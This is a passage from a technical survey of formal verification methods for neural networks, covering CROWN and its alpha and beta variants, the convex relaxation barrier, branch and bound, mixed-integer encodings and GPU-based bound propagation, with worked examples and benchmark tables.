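Zhang and colleagues measured CROWN by the largest tolerance at which it could prove that a network would not reassign an image to a randomly chosen wrong class. They compared it with Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose upper and lower lines must be parallel. On a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, CROWN raised the average tolerance from Fast-Lin's 0.00134 to 0.00169, or 26%, and the average time per image from 9 to 17 seconds. On a six-layer network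 with 2,048 neurons per layer, more than 10,000 in total, CROWN took about 49 seconds per image on one processor thread. Reluplex could run only on the smallest networks in the comparison, where it found the exact tolerance but was orders of magnitude slower.

### Tuning the lower slopes

CROWN chooses the slope a of each lower bound a·z to minimize the area between that line and the ReLU. The area is a·l²/2 to the left of 0 and (1 − a)·u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in a, so it is smallest at a = 0 or a = 1. CROWN therefore sets a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise.

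The relaxation with the smallest area does not always give the best bound. To bound y from below in the two-ReLU example, CROWN replaces both ReLUs with their lower lines. If both lines have slope a, then y ≥ a·z1 + a·z2 = 2a·x1, which is at least −2a. CROWN's rule sets a = 1, because u equals |l|, and gives −2. Lower lines parallel to the upper ones have a = 0.5 and give −1, while a = 0 gives 0, the true minimum. All three bounds are valid, but only the last would prove a property such as y ≥ −0.5.

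*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. The final bound is a function of all the slopes, and the software can compute its gradient automatically. In the example, the bound is −2a, so its derivative is −2 and each step lowers a until it reaches 0. After every step, α-CROWN moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. It can stop at any time because every choice of slopes in that range gives a valid bound.

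Wong and Kolter had already found these slopes in the dual LP, as free variables between 0 and 1, but fixed them at u/(u − l) to keep the backward pass simple. For given l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as solving the LP over all the triangles. According to Xu and colleagues, gradient ascent on a graphics processor can reach such bounds one or two orders of magnitude faster than an LP solver.

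α-CROWN can even improve on that LP. The limits l and u in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so tuning the slopes can also shrink the later triangles. An LP solver has to keep l and u fixed, because the constraints would no longer be linear if they were variables. Xu and colleagues plot one case in which the LP starts out far ahead of CROWN with its default slopes, and tuning soon overtakes it. A new LP built from the tuned limits was slightly better again.

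None of this makes the method complete. In the two-ReLU example, the upper bound uses only the upper lines, so the lower slopes have no effect on it. The limits of −2 and 2 are already exact, so they cannot be tightened. Solving the LP does not help either. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where z1 = z2 = 1, the triangles allow r1 = r2 = 1.5, so the LP optimum is 3, while the network outputs 2.

### The convex relaxation barrier

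Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that these methods all share one limit, despite hopes in 2018 that faster and tighter versions would close the gap. Their theorem covers every method that replaces each activation function separately with convex constraints, whether it solves the resulting program, solves the dual or propagates lines. For a ReLU network, no such method can give tighter bounds than the triangle LP in which l and u for each ReLU are themselves optima of triangle LPs. This limit also applies to α-CROWN, which can beat only LPs that start from looser values of l and u.

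Salman and colleagues computed the limit to find out how much it matters. They solved two LPs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then the final LPs for each image. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. The goal was to bound the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change. Attacks give a lower bound, because each success is a real error, and proofs give an upper bound, because each proven image is safe. A mixed-integer solver, run for up to one hour per image, gave both bounds.

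The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Training | Tolerance | Attack (lower bound) | Mixed-integer solver | Best triangle LP (upper bound) | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
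| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best LP failed to prove 61.59% of the test images safe, while the mixed-integer solver left at most 34.37% unproven. At least 27% of all test images were therefore safe, but the relaxation could not prove it. Solving the LP exactly took an enormous amount of computation and improved on the fast bound by less than 10 percentage points.

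In another experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest tolerance that each method could certify, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified tolerance. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times larger. These factors overstate the looseness of the relaxation by an unknown amount, because an attack may miss the smallest harmful change. The sample is also small, so the comparison with the mixed-integer solver is more reliable.

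On the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method to have good bounds, however, the LP came within 3 percentage points of the exact answer. Salman and colleagues therefore do not consider the barrier fatal for someone who can choose how to train the network. It matters most to an engineer who has to verify a finished network as it is.

### Relaxing several ReLUs together

The triangle treats z as free to take any value from l to u, whatever the other neurons in the layer do. In the two-ReLU example it relaxes r1 and r2 over the square on which z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2. But the inputs only reach the part of that square where |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. A multi-neuron relaxation uses this by constraining several ReLU outputs together. Here a valid joint constraint is

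r1 + r2 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1,

while adding up the two separate upper lines gives the same expression with 2 in place of 1. The right-hand side equals x1 + 1. The left-hand side is a convex function of the inputs, so it is enough to compare the two sides at the four corners of the input square. Both are 2 at the corners with x1 = 1 and 0 at the corners with x1 = −1. The constraint therefore holds everywhere, and it gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. That proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting any ReLU into cases.

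Finding such constraints in a real network takes a lot of computation. A group of k ReLUs has up to 2^k activation patterns, and a layer of 100 ReLUs contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A verifier therefore has to pick a few small groups that are likely to give a large improvement.

Another way past the barrier is to relax one ReLU at a time, together with the weighted sum that feeds into it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea into a propagation algorithm that beat the best triangle LP in its experiments. In the example, r1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, r2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding these bounds shows that r1 + r2 is again at most 2. These constraints escape the barrier because they depend on the individual inputs, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only their sum. Salman and colleagues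 also point to semidefinite programming, a more general and slower form of convex optimization that can represent interactions within a layer. It is sometimes tighter than the triangle LP and sometimes looser.

ERAN was the first verifier in the competition to use multi-neuron constraints and cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove false behaviours from a relaxation. Brix and colleagues report that the two best tools of 2022 combined such constraints with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that that year's winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses cutting planes on top of α-CROWN.

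### Zonotopes and star sets

CROWN carries inequalities backwards from the output, while other methods carry a set of possible values forwards from the input. A zonotope describes such a set by writing each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Applying a weight matrix to this form adds no approximation error. For an unstable ReLU, the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new variable for the position between them.

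In the example, e1 and e2 are the inputs x1 and x2. Each ReLU output becomes 0.5z + 0.5 plus 0.5 times a new variable, e3 or e4, so y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4. This ranges from −1 to 3, the same range that substitution gives with parallel lines. One forward pass computes l and u for every layer, but each unstable ReLU adds a variable.

Salman and colleagues include the zonotope verifiers AI² and DeepZ in their framework, so the barrier also limits these verifiers. DeepZ encloses the ReLU more tightly than AI² does and clearly outperformed it. CROWN and DeepPoly did better still, because their lower bounding lines need not be parallel to the upper ones.

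A star set has the same form as a zonotope, except that any linear inequalities may constrain the shared variables. It can therefore represent the whole triangle, with a new variable for the ReLU output and the three sides as constraints. Finding l and u then requires solving linear programs again. Tran and colleagues applied star sets to networks in 2019. In 2021 they added a zonotope pre-filter that identifies many stable ReLUs with little computation, which leaves fewer programs to solve. A star-set method can also be exact if it splits the set in two at each unstable ReLU.

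### Smooth activations and attention

Substitution needs only a line above and a line below each activation function, so the function need not be piecewise linear. Zhang and colleagues used this to cover the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the whole input range is positive, the chord between the end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. If the range is negative, the chord lies above and the tangent below. If the range includes 0, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at a positive input, which is found by binary search. If that input would lie beyond the right end point, the chord is used as the upper line instead. The lower line is constructed symmetrically, starting from the right end point.

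The extra computing time is small. On the network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, the average rose from 49 seconds with ReLUs to 60 seconds with hyperbolic tangents.

Attention, the central operation of the Transformer architecture, is harder to bound because it multiplies computed values together. It also applies the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Each of these steps has linear bounds. The exponential is convex, and so is 1/s for positive s, so a tangent bounds each function from below and a chord bounds it from above. For a product of two values p and q that each range from −1 to 1, (p + 1)(q + 1) ≥ 0 gives pq ≥ −p − q − 1, and (1 − p)(q + 1) ≥ 0 gives pq ≤ q − p + 1.

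These planes are loose. At p = q = 0, they allow any value from −1 to 1, although the product is 0. A Transformer contains many such products in sequence, and loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in all later layers. Ladner and colleagues list Transformers, recurrent networks and trigonometric functions among what α,β-CROWN can process. Whether the bounds are tight enough to prove anything depends on the network and the size of the input region.

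## Branch and bound over ReLU activations

Linear bound propagation leaves the two-ReLU example undecided, because it gives an upper bound of 3 on y and the property requires a bound of 2.5. Branch and bound can finish the proof by splitting the problem into cases whenever the bound is too loose, bounding each case separately, and discarding the cases whose bounds prove the property. Most verifiers split on an unstable ReLU, which lets them replace its relaxation with an exact line in each case.

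| Case | Bound on y from CROWN | Its maximum over the input square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on the first ReLU |
| First inactive | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| First active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split on the second ReLU |
| First active, second active | 2·x1 | 2 | closed |
| First active, second inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |

The proof that y ≤ 2.5 closes three cases, although there are four activation patterns, because when the first ReLU is inactive, the bound is tight enough even with the second ReLU still unstable. The saving is much greater in a larger network, since closing a case with k unstable ReLUs rules out up to 2^k patterns at once.

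### Logical solvers as branch and bound

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) analysed Reluplex and Planet (Ehlers's verifier built around a SAT solver) in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, and showed that the SMT-based verifiers of the time were already branch-and-bound algorithms. A branch-and-bound algorithm needs a way to bound a case, a rule for splitting it and a rule for choosing which open case to work on next.

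An optimizer maximizing y keeps the best value found so far and discards every case whose upper bound does not exceed it. To decide whether y ≤ 2.5, it can start with 2.5 as that value and discard a case when the relaxation allows no y above 2.5. A theory solver likewise discards a case when it finds the relaxed constraints together with y > 2.5 unsatisfiable.

| Verifier | Bounding | Splitting | Next case |
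|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | simplex with r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u for each unstable ReLU | a ReLU that has needed too many repairs | no priority |
| Planet | triangle relaxation, built once for the whole input region | any undecided ReLU | no priority |
| Mixed-integer solver | LP in which 0–1 variables may take fractional values | a 0–1 variable | the solver's own rules |
| BaBSB, by Bunel and colleagues | triangle relaxation, rebuilt for every case | an input range, chosen by trial bounds | the case with the worst bound |

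The relaxation in Reluplex is looser than the triangle relaxation. In the two-ReLU example, it allows r1 = r2 = 2 and therefore y = 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic, while the triangle limits y to 3. Reluplex's repairs correspond to a heuristic search for a counterexample in branch and bound.

Bunel and colleagues compared the verifiers on 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and two hours per property. Reluplex, the best existing tool, solved 79.26%. BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

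BaBSB was much slower per case. On a subset of 20 properties it took 1.81 seconds for each case, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. It won because it needed far fewer cases. Two changes account for most of this:

- **Rebuilding the relaxation.** After a split, the limits l and u of other ReLUs often become narrower, which shrinks their triangles. A variant that split on ReLUs, as Planet does, and used the same triangles but rebuilt them for every case clearly outperformed Planet.
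- **Choosing the split by its effect.** BaBSB computes a quick bound for every possible split, using Wong and Kolter's dual method, and makes the split with the best result. This cut the number of cases by a factor of ten compared with always halving the widest input range.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of these changes, because Planet and Reluplex used the open-source LP solver GLPK while the new methods used the commercial solver Gurobi. The ranking also depends on the network. On 500 properties of a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions, most tools finished in about 10 seconds. Planet and Reluplex were among the fastest, and the variant with ReLU splits and rebuilt triangles was much slower. Better bounds justified the extra computation on the deeper ACAS Xu networks, where looseness in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer.

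### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer solver runs branch and bound internally, so an engineer only has to supply the constraints. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found that the quality of those constraints makes an enormous difference. For an unstable ReLU with limits l and u, they use a variable a restricted to 0 and 1 and four inequalities:

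- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z
- r ≤ u·a
- r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0. If a can take fractional values, the constraints give exactly the triangle relaxation. In the two-ReLU example, the last two inequalities are r ≤ 2a and r ≤ z + 2(1 − a), and their average is r ≤ 0.5z + 1, the triangle's upper side. This encoding is far tighter than the one Katz and colleagues gave to Gurobi, which used one very large constant.

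Tjeng and colleagues first use interval arithmetic to compute bounds l and u on each ReLU's input z. They solve LPs for tighter bounds only when interval arithmetic doesn't determine the sign of z, because a ReLU whose input has a known sign needs no binary variable a.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a tolerance of 0.1. Their exact verifier spent most of its time on bounding. It took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, with 3.44 seconds for computing the limits l and u and 0.08 for the search. These limits left little to search. The solver examined 1.9 cases per image on average, and at least half of the images needed no search at all. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, the average rose to 1,279 cases and the time to 4,598 seconds. When they computed the limits for all valid images instead of only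 those within the tolerance, the solver examined 650 cases on average.

The number of unstable ReLUs also predicts running time much better than network size does. All the networks below classify MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | with Wong and Kolter's bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
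| Small convolutional | with Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, two layers | on attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, one layer | with a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The slowest network to verify has only 500 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues point to a second factor, the number of wrong classes that bounds alone can rule out. Before the search, bounds ruled out none of the nine wrong classes in the slowest network but nearly seven in the large convolutional network.

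Tjeng and colleagues determined that the small convolutional network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound has an exact robust error of 4.38% for changes of at most 0.1 per pixel. The strongest attack they tried had shown that the error was at least 4.11%, and Wong and Kolter's bound had guaranteed that it was at most 5.82%.

They also report finding the smallest harmful change to an MNIST image two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though they took Reluplex's times from another paper. Their largest network has 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images. But this network had been trained to be easy to verify, which greatly reduced its accuracy. It misclassifies 72.93% of the unaltered test images, which count as errors from the start.

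### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

ReluVal, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2018, splits the input region instead of the ReLUs. It bounds the network's output over each part with symbolic intervals, which keep values as linear expressions in the inputs so that terms can cancel. Each part is still a box, so a fast bounding method can process it without extra constraints.

Input splitting also proves y ≤ 2.5 in the two-ReLU example. With CROWN's bounds, the half where x1 ≤ 0 has a bound of about 1.33 and needs no further splitting. The other half has a bound of about 2.67, so it is halved again, which gives bounds of 1.8 for x1 between 0 and 0.5 and 2.4 for x1 between 0.5 and 1. All three remaining boxes now have bounds below 2.5. The property y ≤ 2 is also true, but input splitting would never finish proving it. The line z2 = 0 passes through the box around the corner (1, 1) however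 small that box becomes, so the second ReLU stays unstable and the bound stays slightly above 2. ReLU splitting proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before.

Which method works better usually depends on the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and Bunel and colleagues found little difference there between splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each one's range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, therefore developed a ReLU-splitting strategy for convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only ReLU splits for the same reason.

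Input splitting remains in use for small problems. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, and CORA splits both at the same time (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

A verifier that splits ReLUs has to choose among hundreds of candidates, and fully bounding every option would take too long. BaBSR, a strategy from Bunel, Lu and colleagues, estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, computes real bounds for them by propagation and picks the best. Other researchers have trained a graph neural network to make the choice. A poor choice slows verification but cannot make a verdict wrong, since the two cases of a split always cover the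 original problem.

### Split constraints as multipliers

Besides making a ReLU linear, a split restricts the inputs to those for which z has the required sign. An LP solver adds this restriction as a constraint, but CROWN cannot enforce it because its last step maximizes over the whole input box.

An example of this loss is the output −ReLU(z2), where z2 = x1 − x2 and both inputs are again in [−1, 1]. In the active case the output is −z2, which has a maximum of 2 over the box, at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. But z2 is −2 at that point, so the point is outside the active case, which requires z2 ≥ 0 and has a true maximum of 0.

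β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, repairs this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the active case z2 is at least 0, so adding β·z2 to the output can only raise it, and any upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the output. The sum is

−z2 + β·z2 = (β − 1)(x1 − x2),

and its maximum over the box is 2·|1 − β|. With β = 0 this is CROWN's bound of 2, and with β = 1 it is 0, the correct value. The added term is negative for inputs outside the case, which lowers the bound exactly where CROWN had been too pessimistic.

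In a deeper network, β-CROWN follows CROWN's backward substitution and adds one step at each ReLU layer. Once the bound has the form y ≤ B·z + d′, it adds β_j·z_j for every ReLU that a split has made active and subtracts β_j·z_j for every ReLU made inactive. Then it substitutes the previous layer as usual. Each split ReLU has its own multiplier β_j, and the extra work for one pass is negligible.

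### Why an LP solver is no longer necessary

The multipliers are the variables of the dual LP. In the example, the original LP is to maximize −x1 + x2 over the box, subject to x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The dual approach removes the constraint and charges for violating it:

1. For any fixed β ≥ 0, let g(β) be the maximum over the box of −x1 + x2 + β(x1 − x2). This equals 2·|1 − β|.
2. Every g(β) is at least the optimum of the original LP, because the added term is never negative where the constraint holds. This is weak duality, and it makes every choice of β sound.
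3. The dual problem is to find the β that makes g(β) smallest. By strong duality, a theorem about LPs that have an optimum, this smallest value equals the optimum of the original LP. Here both are 0.

The triangle relaxation of each ReLU that is still unstable also has multipliers, including μ for the constraint r ≥ 0 and γ for r ≥ z. Wang and colleagues show that CROWN's adjustable lower slope equals γ/(μ + γ), so the slopes and the β values together describe the dual of the full LP with split constraints. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the LP's bound.

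A verifier can therefore replace the LP solver with gradient steps. At β = 0 the derivative of 2·|1 − β| is −2, so the first step raises β, and later steps move it towards 1. Each step is one backward pass through the network, and Wang and colleagues take 20 steps. As with α-CROWN, the verifier can stop at any time and also tune l and u.

β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete if it can keep splitting until no unstable ReLU is left and then finds the best multipliers in every remaining case. Each case is then an ordinary LP, the β values are the only free variables, and the gradient method has no local optimum to get stuck in. Wang and colleagues use a line search, which adjusts the length of each step, to guarantee convergence.

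Completeness also requires the verifier to recognize cases that contain no inputs. Suppose a third ReLU has the input z3 = x1 + x2 − 0.5. It cannot be active while the first ReLU, with input z1 = x1 + x2, is inactive. If both multipliers equal β, they add −β·z1 + β·z3 = −0.5β to the bound. Raising β enough pushes the bound below any threshold, so the verifier can close the case. CROWN without multipliers cannot detect such contradictions, so Xu and colleagues still needed an LP solver in *Fast and Complete*.

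This guarantee rarely applies in practice. Wang and colleagues note that a run usually reaches a verdict or times out before splitting every unstable ReLU.

### Speed compared with LP-based search

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 100 robustness properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives averages for two of them, Base and Deep.

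| Verifier | Base: time | Base: branches | Base: timeouts | Deep: time | Deep: branches | Deep: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver, BaBSR splits | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 2,850 s | – | 68% | 2,302 s | – | 40% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| Relaxation tighter than the triangle, BaBSR splits | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% | 190 s | 2,492 | 2% |
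| β-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB splits | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN was on average about 10 times faster than the LP-based search on the Base network and 450 times faster on the Deep network. Wang and colleagues claim a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude, based on plots of how many properties each tool solved within a given time. The averages understate the speedup because the one-hour limit cuts off the longest runs of the LP-based search.

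The LP-based search took about 2.3 seconds per branch on Base, while β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond. Part of this roughly 5,000-fold difference comes from hardware, since β-CROWN bounded many cases at once on a graphics processor and the LP solver ran on an ordinary processor. Wang and colleagues also copied the other tools' results from earlier publications. *Fast and Complete* is a fairer comparison for judging the multipliers, because it also used CROWN on a graphics processor but ignored the split constraints. On Deep, it needed 12 times as many branches and 17 times as much time as β-CROWN with BaBSR splits.

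The best strategy also changed once each branch took less time to process. Bunel and colleagues had gained most from recomputing every l and u after each split. Wang and colleagues compute these bounds once at the start and afterwards update only those of the ReLU they split. They accept looser bounds because, on most networks, the time is better used to explore more branches. On Base, the verifier with the tighter relaxation needed a fortieth as many branches as β-CROWN with the same splitting rule, but it took longer and timed out about equally often.

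Branch and bound also overcomes the convex relaxation barrier, which limits the bound for each case but not the result of combining many cases. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN proved 15.8% of 1,000 test images robust. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes several ReLUs together, proved 59.8%, averaging 42 seconds per image. β-CROWN proved 72.7%, averaging 7 seconds per image, and attacks showed that at most 73.2% can be robust. On an MNIST network trained on attacked images, β-CROWN proved 70.5% of 200 images robust in about 21 seconds each, while a semidefinite method proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

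Other networks leave larger gaps. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, also trained on attacked images, β-CROWN proved 46.5% of images robust, while attacks put the upper limit at 65%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that all branch-and-bound verifiers were still limited to networks far smaller than those used for ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs.

### Cuts, other nonlinear functions and clipping

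Wang and colleagues built β-CROWN into the verifier α,β-CROWN, and its developers have since added methods that reduce the number of branches needed. One of them, GCP-CROWN, adds cutting planes to bound propagation. A cut can enter the bound through a multiplier, just as a split constraint does. In the two-ReLU example, the joint constraint r1 + r2 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 holds everywhere, so γ(0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 − r1 − r2) is never negative for γ ≥ 0. Adding this term to y = r1 + r2 and substituting as usual gives y ≤ x1 + 2 − γ for any γ from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 the bound is 2. A newer method, BICCOS, learns its cuts from cases the search has already closed.

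GenBaB extends branch and bound to functions other than the ReLU. One split makes a ReLU linear, but a sigmoid or a product of two values stays nonlinear after any number of splits. Splitting still helps because linear bounds fit a shorter range better. For a product pq with both factors between −1 and 1, splitting p at 0 reduces the widest gap between the best linear bounds from 2 to 1. Repeated splits can make the gap as small as necessary but never remove it, which is why Wang and colleagues consider completeness hard to guarantee for such functions.

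α,β-CROWN has not abandoned general-purpose solvers altogether. Ladner and colleagues report that on smaller networks it still uses the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with l and u supplied by α-CROWN.

Clip-and-Verify, which the developers added in 2025, removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the ReLU inputs over the rest. In the two-ReLU example, CROWN's first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2, so any input that violates y ≤ 2.5 must have x1 > 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. On the remaining strip, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. CROWN's new bound there is y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, and this proves the property without a split.

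In a description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the developers report a saving of over 50% in both problem size and running time for networks that serve as Lyapunov functions. A steady decrease in such a function proves that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

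## GPUs and automatic differentiation in verifier design

β-CROWN is fast partly because it runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Hardware makers developed GPUs to draw computer graphics, and today they also train most large neural networks. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, compare them with ordinary processors (CPUs). A CPU has a few powerful cores with their own control units and keeps the delay of each step short. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that share control units, so it works best when many cores do the same arithmetic on different numbers. On such work its peak speed can be orders of magnitude higher than a CPU's. A long chain of steps, each dependent on the last, leaves most of the cores idle.

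### Why bound propagation fits

CROWN's backward substitution is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very well. A verifier can substitute for all the neurons in a layer at once, with one row of coefficients per neuron. Branch and bound supplies more parallel work, because all cases of a query share the network's weights and differ only in the limits l and u, the slopes and the multipliers.

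The two-ReLU example shows how this works. After a split on the first ReLU, the coefficients of z1 and z2 in the upper bound are 0 and 0.5 in the inactive case, and 1 and 0.5 in the active case. The constant is 1 in both. With the two cases stacked as rows, one multiplication by the weight matrix completes the substitution for both (semicolons separate rows):

[0, 0.5; 1, 0.5] · [1, 1; 1, −1] = [0.5, −0.5; 1.5, 0.5]

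With the constant added, the rows are the two bounds that the branch-and-bound proof used after its first split. In a larger network, each case has a matrix of coefficients, and the batch adds one more dimension to the array. Deep-learning software already handles batches of training images this way. It also has fast routines for convolutions, including the transposed convolution that backward substitution needs, because training uses the same operation to compute gradients.

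The main parts of a logical solver run poorly on GPUs. Simplex pivots must run one after another, and batching cases helps little because each case soon needs a different pivot. Classical LP solvers also depend on factorizing sparse matrices, whose entries are mostly 0. Lu and Yang timed three sparse operations on 383 instances from MIPLIB, a standard collection of mixed-integer programs. The GPU's advantage in matrix-vector multiplication grew steadily with problem size. The gain was smaller for Cholesky factorization, which interior-point LP solvers use, and varied with matrix structure. LDL, a related factorization, showed little or no gain on average.

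A database of learned clauses is also hard to process efficiently on a GPU. After setting a variable, the solver looks up the clauses that contain it, and their contents determine which clauses it reads next. The clauses have different lengths and are scattered in memory. GPU cores that share a control unit cannot follow separate paths through them without waiting for one another.

### auto_LiRPA

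Early bound propagation programs each handled a particular type of network, so researchers had to derive and program the substitution for every new architecture. Xu, Shi and colleagues automated this in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) with auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for the deep-learning framework PyTorch. The library treats a network as a computational graph whose nodes are inputs, weights and operations. A developer only has to supply a bounding rule for each type of operation. Three types cover most networks: affine operations such as convolutional layers, functions of one variable such as the ReLU, and functions of two variables such as products. The rules are the usual ones of linear bound propagation, which bound functions of one variable with lines and functions of two with planes.

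The library starts at the output node and applies each node's rule to find the coefficients of the nodes that feed into it. If several operations use the same value, it adds up the coefficients from all of them before it continues. Suppose y = ReLU(z) − z, with z between −2 and 2. The ReLU's upper line contributes 0.5z + 1 and the direct path contributes −z, so y ≤ 1 − 0.5z, which is at most 2, the true maximum. Bounding the two paths separately would give an upper bound of 4. Residual networks, which carry values past some layers and add them back later, contain many such paths.

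Every step of this calculation is ordinary PyTorch arithmetic, so PyTorch can also differentiate it. It records the operations that produced a bound, then computes the derivatives with respect to all slopes and multipliers in one further pass. α-CROWN and β-CROWN use these derivatives for their gradient steps. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. GPUPoly instead uses lower-level custom code written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and Xu and colleagues point out in *Fast and Complete* that gradients are hard to obtain from such code.

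A verifier that can process an architecture may still produce bounds too loose to be useful. The auto_LiRPA paper tests two sentiment classifiers against an attacker who may replace words with synonyms. A normally trained Transformer classified 82.0% of the test sentences correctly. The library proved that 65.0% stay correct when one word may change and 38.7% when six may change, while interval arithmetic proved 0.6%. For a normally trained recurrent network, no method proved more than 0.6%. After Xu and colleagues trained both networks with the bounds, the library could prove that about 77% of the sentences stay correct under six replacements, but ordinary accuracy fell by roughly 4 to 5 percentage points.

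### Bounding hundreds of cases at once

*Fast and Complete* uses auto_LiRPA inside branch and bound. Its algorithm keeps a list of open cases:

1. Bound the whole input region, with 100 gradient steps on the slopes.
2. Take a batch of cases from the list and split each on the ReLU that BaBSR selects.
3. Bound all the new cases together on the GPU, with up to 10 gradient steps.
4. Discard the cases whose bounds prove the property and return the others to the list.
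5. Repeat from step 2. If the list grows beyond 12,000 cases, send them to an LP solver.

The batch size was 400 for the Base network and 200 for the Wide and Deep networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. GPU memory limited the number of stored cases to 12,000.

The verifier needs the LP solver for completeness, because bound propagation without β-CROWN's multipliers cannot detect cases with contradictory splits. Xu and colleagues give the example f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1] and the property f ≥ 0. The output is always 0, but the case with the first ReLU inactive and the second active gets a lower bound of −1. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier cannot resolve this case without the LP solver. They prove that the method is complete if linear programming detects every such case once all its ReLUs are fixed.

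When the LP solver closes a case, the verifier tries to close that case's parent. If it succeeds, it removes all of the parent's other descendants from the search.

### How much of the gain comes from the hardware

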